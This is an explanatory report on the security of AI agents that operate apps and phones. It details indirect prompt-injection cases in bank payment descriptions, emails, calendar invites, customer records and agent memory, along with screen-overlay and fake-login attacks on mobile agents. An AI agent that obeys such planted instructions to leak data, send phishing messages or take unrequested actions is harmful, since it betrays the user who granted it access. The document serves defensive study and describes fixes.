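# Security of AI agents that operate apps and devices for their users

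## How agents operate apps and why outside text can steer them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by acting in apps, on websites or in a device's settings. For example, a chatbot can draft a reply to a hotel, while an agent can also find the hotel's email, check the calendar and send the reply. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description close to common usage in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

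The security problem comes from the text an agent has to read while carrying out a task. For example, the agent may read an email written by a hotel or by someone posing as the hotel, and the AI model inside the agent cannot reliably distinguish the email's text from the user's request. A stranger who can get text in front of the agent can therefore sometimes change what it does, using access the user granted for other purposes.

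Agents of this kind reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. Apple released Siri AI, a version of its assistant that works across apps, on September 14. According to PhoneArena, it completes tasks in more than 300,000 apps. Meta had launched its personal agent, Muse, six days earlier (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Regular use was lower, at least early on. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal figures cited in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Muse helps people shop, and Meta plans to take a cut of the sales (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

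OpenAI's counterpart is a family of always-on assistants called Dots, which the company opened to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists intended uses, such as noticing that a recently bought television has dropped in price and starting a refund request once the user approves. American subscribers can also approve purchases by a Dot. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot will soon have its own email address. Strangers will then be able to send messages to the Dot directly.

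### One errand, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to a guesthouse's email about next week's booking with an arrival time. Ordinary software around the AI model, called the harness, assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available actions and perhaps some context, such as the week's calendar. The model outputs a call to one of the listed actions, in this case a mail search for the guesthouse's name. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the prompt.

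On the next pass, the model's input includes the guesthouse's email, and the model requests a calendar lookup for the train times. The harness adds the times to the input. On the pass after that, the model writes a reply and calls the send action. It then writes a short note to the user, and the loop stops.

Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk at the company's 2026 developer conference, describes the same cycle. At each turn the model outputs an action, an executor runs it, and the result goes back to the model for the next turn. The model's output determines the action and its details, such as the recipient and the wording. Each result becomes part of the input for the next decision, so the guesthouse's email helps determine what the agent does after opening it.

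### The routes into apps

The agent in this example could get at the mailbox in several ways, which expose it to different amounts of other people's text.

The tidiest way for an agent to operate an app is through a structured app action, an operation that the app declares for assistants to call. Apple's system for this is App Intents. To let Siri delete photos in an app, a developer writes that operation to fit Apple's template, and it becomes one of the tools available to Siri's model. Android's equivalent is AppFunctions, which Google (2026) introduced in February as a way for apps to expose data and functions directly to agents. Developers annotate the functions they want to offer, and an agent can find them and run them on the device. An agent that uses an app this way sees only what the function returns and does only what the function permits. Text written by outsiders can still reach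 it, however, for example when a function returns emails.

Many apps declare no functions for an agent to call, so the agent operates them as a person would, by reading the screen and tapping or typing. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that Google had added this screen automation to Android as a fallback for apps without AppFunctions. Examples included a complicated pizza order and a ride with several stops. The user can watch a live view and take over.

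*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sorts screen-operating agents by how they perceive the phone. Some use screenshots. Others read the accessibility tree, a structured description of buttons, labels and text fields that Android keeps for the screen readers blind people use. Hybrid agents combine a screenshot with similar structured information. An agent that has only a screenshot must tap at coordinates, while one that has the tree can select a named element.

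In the screenshot loop they describe, the agent relies on a picture of the screen to choose each action. The user enters a task, and the agent captures the phone's screen. Software then draws numbered boxes around the elements a finger could tap and sends the marked-up image, the task and a history of earlier actions to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model returns a decision in a fixed format, such as an instruction to tap element 3. The software turns that into a touch or a keystroke, the screen changes, and the agent takes another capture. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete, an error stops it or it reaches a step limit.

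A screen agent running the guesthouse errand would go through the inbox to find the right message. It would read every subject line on display, any notification that appeared meanwhile, and any ads in the mail app. It can also do anything in the app that a user can do by tapping.

The remaining route bypasses the phone's apps. The user connects a mail, calendar or shopping account to an agent that runs on a company's servers, or the agent uses the service's website in a browser. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement. Many agents connect to accounts through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data. An account connection can give the agent access to years of correspondence, far more than fits on a screen,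 and the agent can keep working after the user puts the phone away.

### Who supplies the agent

The routes an agent can use depend a good deal on who made it. First-party agents are built into the device by the company that controls its operating system or by the device's manufacturer. Siri is one example, and Zhang and colleagues give Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi as others. They note that such agents have privileged access to sensors, system services and protected programming interfaces. However, these agents do not transfer well to other makers' devices.

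Third-party agents come from another developer, and the user adds them. Muse on the iPhone is one example. The five that Zhang and colleagues tested are open-source research projects that run on a PC and control an Android phone through a debugging interface. The phones had no dedicated channel for agents to send commands to apps, so the developers used channels built for other purposes.

Operating systems also differ in how much say users have over which software gets deep access. In the most closed systems, the platform owner, the company that controls the operating system, decides. In the most open ones, users and any developer can decide. Real systems fall somewhere between, and the same system can be more open for some features than for others. Android is largely open in that it lets people install apps from outside Google's store, but for now it is fairly closed in how it lets apps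 use each other's functions. An app needs a special system permission to query the functions that other apps offer, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, and while the feature remains experimental, Google admits only a limited number of apps and system agents to the whole pipeline.

### Why a stranger's text can work as a command

Text arriving by any of these routes reaches the language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the guesthouse's email into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. The software developer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes everything as getting "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The harness can put a label before the email to mark it as someone else's writing, but the label also consists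 of tokens, and the model may not give it the weight the developer intended.

So the agent can end up following a sentence in the email that is written as an instruction. Willison named this prompt injection in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The comparison is useful mostly because it shows how the two attacks differ.

A website that looks customers up by name might build its query by inserting the visitor's text into a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the program send the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database never interprets that text as part of the command, whatever it contains.

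Language models have no equivalent protection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a parameterised query can enforce the boundary between them. Inside a language model, writes David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark outside text as data, scan for attacks or train a model to favour its own instructions. These measures may lower the odds of a successful injection, but they all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never be properly fixed in the way SQL injection can be.

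David C presents this as a judgement about likelihood. It applies to current large language models and leaves open the possibility that somebody will design a model that keeps instructions and data apart internally. The judgement is based on how the models work. Blocking more phrases would not fix the underlying weakness, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

Willison and David C agree on the mechanism but differ over the name "prompt injection". Willison chose it because the attack, like SQL injection, mixes trusted and untrusted material. David C has found that security professionals who know SQL injection hear the word "injection" and assume a comparable remedy exists. Even with a remedy, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and safer defaults became normal only after years of breaches. David C fears a similar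 wave as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In the direct form, the person using the system types the hostile text, like a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund limits. In the indirect form, the instructions are in something the system retrieves, such as a web page, document or search result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who needs no access to a recruiter's screening software because a line hidden in the CV tells it to approve the candidate. Willison prefers to keep "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the mixing of text from different sources, and uses "jailbreaking" for tricking a model directly into producing forbidden output. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the whole subject as an embarrassment for the model maker rather than a problem for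 them.

### What an injection can change

Apple's security engineers distinguish two effects of an indirect injection. In the first, which they call data poisoning, the agent takes the action the user wanted but with details the attacker chose. In their example, a user asks to send a message to their mother, and the agent sends it to the attacker. (The term more often refers to tampering with a model's training data.) In the second, action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the agent takes. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent instead opens a malicious web page with the email's contents attached to the address.

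Data poisoning is probably the harder of the two to notice, because a user who asked for a reply to the guesthouse sees a message go out, as expected.

How much damage either can do depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison's rule of thumb is the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to collect private data and send it out. By June 2025, Willison had listed seventeen products in which this kind of theft had turned up since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the specific channel through which data could leave. Such fixes do little for people who build their own agent from several suppliers' tools, because no vendor oversees the combination. A single email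 tool can also provide all three parts of the trifecta, because a mailbox holds private data, accepts text from anyone and can send messages.

The guesthouse errand has the full set, and so did Apple's demonstration introducing Siri AI in June 2026, as described in Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. A presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, and drafted an invitation for a group chat. This one request involved web content, private messages and an outgoing text, and it would be hard to design a useful personal assistant that kept them apart. When Apple postponed an earlier version of these features in March 2025, Willison (2025), in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, guessed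 that this combination was the reason. Apple told reporters that the work was taking longer than expected.

Apple widens the last part of the trifecta from communication to any action with a side effect. An injected instruction can spend money, delete photos or operate a physical device without sending anything to anyone. Some side effects are easy to overlook, such as the text label a model can write when it sets a timer. An injection could place further instructions in that label, and they would return to the prompt the next time the user asked for a list of timers.

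### An old problem with a new deputy

Computer scientists named the underlying weakness long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, and Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could save them. The system's billing file was in the same directory, so the permission covered that file too, although the compiler had no need to write to it and customers had no right to change it.

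Then a customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Lecture notes from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, use a simplified version of the case to show the flaw. The compiler held authority from both the system and the customer, and it used the system's authority to carry out the customer's request.

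An agent that forwards private mail because of instructions in an email is in the same position as the compiler. The user gave the agent access to the mailbox and permission to send mail, so a check that tests only whether the agent may send mail will pass.

Hardy's subtitle, "why capabilities might have been invented", refers to the classical fix. A capability is a reference that combines a file's name with permission to use it. If customers have to give the compiler a capability, they can offer only files that they themselves may write to, which excludes the billing file. This works because each reference reaches the compiler by a known path and stays separate from the others. In an agent's model, however, text from different sources has already mixed by the time the model produces an action, and the output carries no reliable record of whose words prompted it.

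That is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to plan for confusion by reducing how often it happens and how much harm it can do. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Who attacks whom

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about who is attacking and with what means, has an honest user, an agent that its developer built in good faith, and a hostile outsider. The outsider cannot alter the model or the operating system and does not have the user's password, but can put something where the agent will read it. Apple advises developers to treat anything from an external entity as a possible point of attack. This includes posts from friends and the user's own calendar, since anyone can send an invitation. Zhang and colleagues assume a stronger attacker who already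 has a malicious app on the phone, though it is an ordinary app without control of the system.

Several related problems fall outside these assumptions. Apple's talk excludes harmful model output and users who try to get around a model's guardrails. The Frontier Model Forum excludes criminals who use their own agents to break into other people's systems. Agents that go wrong without an attacker are harder to separate out. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz gave two reasons for keeping email and bank details from both Muse and Dots: others could take advantage of the agents, or the agents could exceed their instructions. Only the first involves an attacker, but an agent that cannot empty a bank account on a stranger's instructions also cannot empty it by mistake. The Frontier Model Forum therefore expects many of the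 same controls to apply to accidental harm.

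## Hostile instructions in messages, web pages and account records

To attack an agent through what it reads, an outsider must be able to write somewhere the agent will look. Email is the obvious place, but there are many others. For example, anyone who sends a bank payment can usually attach a short description, and some banks now offer customers AI assistants that read those descriptions.

### The bunq transfer, from start to finish

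Bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and its app has an AI assistant that answers questions about the customer's account. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the writers' security company, Blue41, used a single small payment to turn the assistant against a customer.

The attacker sends the customer €0.02 and puts the hostile text in the payment's description field. The payment then appears in the transaction history alongside other payments. The attacker needs no malware or access to the customer's phone, and doesn't have to persuade the customer to do anything.

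Later the customer opens the app and asks a routine question, such as what their recent transactions were. The software around the model fetches the records, including the two-cent transfer, and adds them to the model's input. In the demonstration, the model followed the instructions in the stranger's transfer description and wrote a phishing message asking the customer to log in again, as though the bank required it.

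A customer would have little reason to doubt such a message, because it appears inside the bank's own app and can mention real transactions that the assistant has just read. Even an assistant that can only read and answer, with no permission to move money, can mislead a customer who has that permission.

Bunq already had filters against injected instructions. Vissers and Van hamme show that a crude attempt set them off with high confidence, while a more careful one looked like ordinary transaction data to anyone examining it alone. It became dangerous only in combination with the customer's question and the assistant's way of answering. The remedies they discussed with bunq included giving the model fewer fields that outsiders can write, restricting links in its replies and monitoring for odd output. Joint testing then confirmed that bunq's changes had fixed the problem. The attack was a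 controlled demonstration, and no customer lost anything. (Blue41 has also published a version of the case that leaves the bank unnamed and gives the amount as €0.01.)

The security firm Positive Security found a worse version of the problem in the chatbot of a second bank, its own business bank (*Banking AI XSS*, 2026). An attacker could get instructions to the chatbot through an invoice that the customer uploads or through the reference text on incoming one-cent payments. The bank's website ran part of the chatbot's reply as program code, which let the attacker take over the customer's logged-in session. Multi-factor authentication was then the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

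The evidence is stronger for the invoice than for the payments, because the testers typed some of the instructions into the chat themselves when they recorded the payment attack. They were wary of sending too many strange transfers through a live bank. The bank at first thought users could exploit the flaw only against themselves, but it had a fix in place two days after receiving the report in July 2026.

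### Email

Anyone who knows or guesses an email address can send a message to it. The agent may read that message when the user asks for a summary of new mail, or much later, while looking for something else.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on that second kind of reading. Copilot is an assistant for workplace email and documents. It answers a question by retrieving relevant material from everything the employee is allowed to open and adding it to the model's input. Researchers at Aim Security worked out the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

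*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot in which an outsider sends an employee an email that reads like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot about some internal matter and Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own files, the model follows the instructions in the email. It writes confidential details into its reply in a form that makes the employee's software send them to the attacker's server when it displays the reply. The employee does not click on anything and sees at most what looks like a broken image.

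Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, although it works only if the employee asks Copilot a question. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter on outgoing links and its list of approved web domains. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

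In May 2025, a month before EchoLeak became public, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began stripping certain links and images from outside content. Its patches reportedly let organisations keep external messages away from Copilot in some contexts, though Copilot's answers may then miss something relevant.

The subtitle of their paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was real-world in that the researchers broke a commercial product rather than a laboratory model, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

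ShadowLeak, a similar attack that researchers reported in June 2025, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and that users can connect to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email caused the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and send it to a web address the attacker controlled. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

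ShadowLeak stands out because the data left from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran and made the request, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software could both miss it. The same problem exists for any agent that works from a company's cloud, including OpenAI's Dots.

### Calendar invitations

A calendar can be as open to strangers as an inbox. A Google Calendar setting determines whether an invitation appears on the calendar no matter who sent it, only if the sender is known, or only after the user responds to it. Under the first option, a stranger can put an event title in a user's calendar without the user accepting anything. An assistant will read that title when the user asks what is on this week.

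Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used invitations, emails and shared files to attack three versions of Google's Gemini-powered assistant: the website, the phone app and Google Assistant. They describe 14 scenarios. In the best known, the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and during the same conversation the assistant opened the windows of the user's apartment. In others, it switched on the boiler, deleted an appointment or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user to the attacker. The researchers ran all the attacks on their own accounts and in their own surroundings.

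Gemini's calendar agent had no authority over windows. Google had divided the assistant into specialised agents for the calendar, the smart home and so on, and only a central model could start one of them. This separation did not contain the damage, because the calendar agent's output, including the stranger's event title, went back to the central model, which could start the smart-home agent. The flaw is the same as in Hardy's compiler, with one more intermediary.

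The scenarios in which Gemini launched other apps, such as Zoom, worked only on Android, because they relied on operating-system permissions that let the assistant open apps.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a method they adapted from a car-industry security standard. Almost every scenario received the top score for likelihood, which in their method means that the attack is easy: it takes a laptop, an email address and less than a day's preparation. The 73 percent figure therefore doesn't reflect how often anyone attempts these attacks.

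The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google rolled out defences before publication. The assistant now asks the user to confirm more of its sensitive actions, handles web addresses more strictly and runs classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that mitigations could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks and sent the videos to the company.

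However, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on."

### Shared files and customer records

A document can reach an agent either when someone shares it with the user and the agent finds it in a later search, or when the user uploads a file that somebody else wrote. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of both among the 36 incidents and studies it compares. The first route was used in GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that became known in December 2025. Sharing a Google document with an employee was enough to trigger a leak of company data. In January 2026, an uploaded document caused Notion AI to expose personnel records.

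Fewer attackers can use workplace chat, since they need to be able to post there. In the Slack AI case of August 2024, a message in a public channel led the assistant to reveal material from private channels.

ForcedLeak, from July 2025, began with a sales enquiry form on a company's website, which any visitor can fill in. Salesforce's software stored the enquiry as a customer record, and its Agentforce agent later read the record and leaked customer data. The agent could send the data to a web domain that was still on an approved list, although its registration had lapsed and anyone could buy it for $5.

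A record in a trusted system may contain text written by an untrusted person. Companies tend to think of their customer databases as internal, and bank customers probably think of their statements the same way, but enquiry forms and payment descriptions are designed to let outsiders add text to these records. For decades this was harmless because only people read the text.

### Text that outlasts the conversation

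Ending a conversation clears the model's input but does not remove a hostile email from the mailbox. The email's instructions can take effect again a month later if the user asks a question that leads the agent to retrieve it. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, and it also applies to instructions planted in documents and invitations.

In the stronger form, which they call retrieval-independent, the text gets into the assistant's own long-term memory. ChatGPT and Gemini can both save facts about a user, such as a preference for aisle seats, and use them in later conversations. If an attacker's email or web page gets the model to save an instruction there, the instruction comes back every time, whatever the user asks about. Brodt and colleagues' table lists nine cases of the first form of persistence and six of the second.

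SpAIware, from September 2024, is an early example of the second. ChatGPT read a web page containing hostile instructions and saved some of them to memory, after which it could leak data from later conversations. In a demonstration called ZombAI a month later, the saved instruction made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a page the attacker could edit, so the attacker no longer had to decide in advance what the assistant should do.

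Planted text can also spread from one assistant to another. In Morris II, a March 2024 experiment with email assistants, injected instructions made the assistant copy them into outgoing mail, where other people's assistants would read them. ZombieAgent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT that started from an email or a file, spread by similar copying and also persisted in ChatGPT's memory.

Brodt and colleagues argue from cases like these that "prompt injection" is too narrow a term, because the injection is now often just the first step of an attack that behaves like malware. They propose "promptware" instead. Their cases do show this trend. Those from 2023 stopped after two or three stages, while later ones added persistence, remote control and spreading. But most of the 36 cases they list are demonstrations by researchers, so they are much better evidence of what attacks can do than of what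 criminals have done.

Hostile text can also persist outside memory features, in the timer label from Apple's developer talk or in any note, draft or calendar entry that an agent writes and later reads back. The copy can be harder to recognize as hostile than the original, because an email arrives with a stranger's address on it, while a note in the user's own notebook looks as though the user wrote it. Deleting the email doesn't delete the note, so to clean up after an attack, someone has to work out everything the agent wrote after reading the hostile text.

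### What people have planted on the open web

Researchers created the attacks described so far. Two teams searched the public web to find out what other people are doing. Anyone with a website, and often anyone with an account on one, can leave text there for an agent to read as it browses.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. The researchers first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matching text came from articles and teaching material about the subject, so they used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's normal content. People then reviewed the results.

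Much of what remained was fairly mild. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to adopt a silly tone, add context to a summary or recommend the owner's business. Others told AI systems to stay away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files on a user's computer, but these were crude and looked mostly like experiments or pranks. Google found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025, but the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

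In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an independent team, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), examined 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had placed four-fifths of them. Most of the rest were in material others had contributed to a platform, such as job postings, and fewer than 2 percent were in comments and similar user posts. So when a web page contains instructions for an AI, the page's owner most likely wrote them, often just to turn the AI away.

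The aims that Khodayari and colleagues found are consistent with this. They added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections, and sorted the injections by purpose. One injection can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
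| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

They also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing such instructions. Smaller models reading the page as plain text complied most often, in up to 8 percent of trials. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to about 1 percent or less. A summariser can do little harm, so these trials don't measure how much harm the same text could cause when read by an agent with access to a mailbox or a payment card.

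The most important limit of both searches is probably that they began with lists of known phrases. The description on the bunq transfer worked without any such phrase, and the EchoLeak email read like a request to a human colleague. A search of this kind can easily miss attempts that are more careful than the ones it finds. Both searches also covered only public pages. Google's archive leaves out most social media, and neither team could search inboxes or bank records, where an attacker can choose the victim.

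More purposeful attempts have since appeared. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

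### Phishing emails for two readers

Criminals were trying the same thing by email at least a year earlier. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported in July 2025 that analysts at the company, which sells email security, had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking messages. On October 7, 2026, Barracuda described a campaign that used one email to target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

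*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises findings on a phishing email that targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. It included a locked attachment, with the password in the message, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The email also contained hidden text that could make the assistant describe it as genuine or urgent.

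The second part gives the attacker another chance if the first fails. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) points out that if the recipient distrusts the email and moves on, the same message can come back when they ask for a summary of the inbox, this time as a recommendation from a tool they trust. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained an instruction for the summarising AI to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task. An employee who made the change would send the next payment to the attacker.

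Two weeks later, on October 22, the email security company Sublime Security saw a similar approach in invoice fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes messages to financial controllers that appeared to come from their own chief executives or co-founders. The messages contained invoices for about $88,000, a discount that was about to expire and a fake chain of earlier replies. Invoice fraudsters have used such lures for years, but these messages added an invisible instruction for any agent that summarised the mail or acted on it.

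These emails prove that criminals are trying indirect prompt injection on real targets, but not that it works. Barracuda didn't say how many people received the messages in the campaign it described, and Mascellino's account mentions no losses. The hidden text may often have no effect, because some tools discard invisible text before it reaches the model. Arntz notes that the outcome depends on how each tool extracts and prepares an email.

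### Known losses

No victim is known to have lost money or data to any of the indirect attacks described above. The clearest losses occurred when attackers talked to the AI directly. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first real financial damage from this family of attacks, although Freysa was a public contest to persuade the agent to release its funds. In a more ordinary crime, hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts, according to a June 2026 report on the news site KrebsOnSecurity that Positive Security cites.

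One plausible explanation for the lack of known victims, despite the many demonstrations, is that criminals haven't found the technique worth the trouble. Google favours this explanation for the period it studied, because attacks seemed difficult and a compromised assistant often couldn't do anything reliably. It expects attacks to become more worthwhile as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

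The other possibility is that some losses have gone unrecognised. EchoLeak was designed to stop Copilot from naming the malicious email, and ShadowLeak's outgoing request might never have appeared in the user's records. If an employee paid a false invoice because an assistant had marked it urgent, the company would probably record the loss as invoice fraud and never check what the assistant had read.

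## Attacks through the screen and through other installed apps

An agent that works from the screen sees content from many parties. The app in use draws most of what the phone shows, other people's posts and messages fill part of it, and other installed apps can add notifications, pop-up windows and overlays. The model may read all of this as text.

An agent may also read very faint marks that its user overlooks, and the description of the screen that Android keeps for screen readers, which the user normally never sees. A user who watches the phone the whole time can therefore miss the text that misdirects the agent.

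Most of the attacks below require a malicious app on the victim's phone. The app can look like an ordinary notes app. Android normally blocks such an app from accessing other apps' data and functions, but it can get around this through an agent that can operate every app.

### From the screen to the model and back

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published tests of seven attacks on five open-source frameworks in which software on a PC controls an Android phone: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They ran their attacking app on two ordinary phones and tried each attack 20 times per framework. They sort the attacks by "attack surface", the area where an attacker can get in. Some attacks target screen perception, meaning what the agent sees, and the others misuse the channels that carry screenshots and commands between the phone and the PC.

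The loop begins with a screenshot, which includes everything any app has drawn on the screen. An app with permission to draw over other apps can add text to the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues made this text very faint, in some trials fainter than people can normally notice, according to earlier eyesight research. Six vision-language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, still read it in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. A screenshot can also include parts of the image that the phone's hardware hides from view, and all five agents read text placed there.

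An app with access to the accessibility interface can also cover another app with a copy of its login page. The researchers told each agent to log in to WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and all five entered the login details into the copy in every trial. People fall for fake login pages too, but they may wonder why an app is suddenly asking for a password.

Four of the frameworks saved the picture as a file in storage that other apps can use, and the PC fetched it from there. An app with permission to write to that storage could alter the file before the PC fetched it. This attack worked in at least 19 of 20 trials against each of the four. The user can't notice it because the phone's display doesn't change. MobA sends the picture straight to the PC, so there is no file to alter.

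Once the picture arrives, the model interprets it, and the attacker needs no further permission. The evidence is weakest for this step. In the tests of faint and hidden text, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model could read the text, whether or not the agent would have obeyed it. They deliberately did not test which wording would persuade a model.

Finally, the model's decision goes back to the phone as a command, which other apps may be able to read. Three frameworks send some or all of the text they type as a broadcast, an Android message that any installed app can sign up to receive. An app with no permissions could collect that text, and an app with accessibility access could collect what any of the five agents typed.

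The remaining attack reached the PC. Four frameworks inserted the model's text directly into a command for the PC to run, so text planted on the phone's screen could become part of the command. This is essentially the same mistake as SQL injection and, unlike prompt injection, it can be fixed completely by passing the text separately from the command. In a combined demonstration, a user asked AppAgent to send a WeChat message, and the PC ran a harmless command that the researchers had chosen. The malicious app had permission only to draw over other apps and use shared storage.

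Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks, and Mobile-Agent-v3 to all of them.

| Attack surface | Attack | What the malicious app needs | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen perception | Faint text | Permission to draw over other apps | 5 |
| Screen perception | Text in areas the hardware hides | Permission to draw over other apps | 5 |
| Screen perception | Fake login page | Accessibility access | 5 |
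| Misused channels | Altered screenshot | Access to shared storage | 4 |
| Misused channels | Typed text collected from broadcasts | No permission | 3 |
| Misused channels | Typed text collected through the accessibility interface | Accessibility access | 5 |
| Misused channels | Command run on the PC | Depends on how the text gets in | 4 |

### Channels built for other purposes

Zhang and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to the lack of a dedicated channel for an agent's commands, which led the frameworks' developers to use existing channels instead.

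Agents can control a phone through Android's debugging interface, which lets developers control a test phone from a PC. People who use these agents have to keep the interface switched on, which leaves a permanent way to control the phone. Agents can also use the accessibility interface, which lets screen readers for blind people read the screen and help operate the phone. Malicious apps can use the same powers. Neither interface lets an agent verify that a login page belongs to the app it appears to belong to. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents should rely on information from the operating system that no app can fake, but they say the necessary interfaces don't exist yet.

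Google bars apps in its Play store from using Android's accessibility interface, one of the channels that agents borrow, to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Apps may still use it to run a fixed script that a person has written. This wording took effect in January 2026. When announcing it, Google (2025) warned that autonomous use could change a person's settings without permission and get around Android's privacy controls. The rule does not itself give agent developers another way to operate apps.

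An agent built into a phone can control it without a debugging connection to a PC. The Doubao assistant on the Nubia M153, a Chinese smartphone, does this through a system-level permission to simulate taps, according to *Turing Test on Screen* (2026). But it still works out what to do by looking at the screen, so planted text remains a problem.

Several countermeasures that Zhang and colleagues propose are ordinary software engineering. Agents can stream screenshots instead of saving them, send typed text to one named recipient, and keep the model's text separate from commands on the PC. They can also increase a screenshot's contrast before the model reads it, which gives partial protection against faint text. To catch fake pages, an agent can check which app is in front before and after each action and compare it with a list of apps the task should involve.

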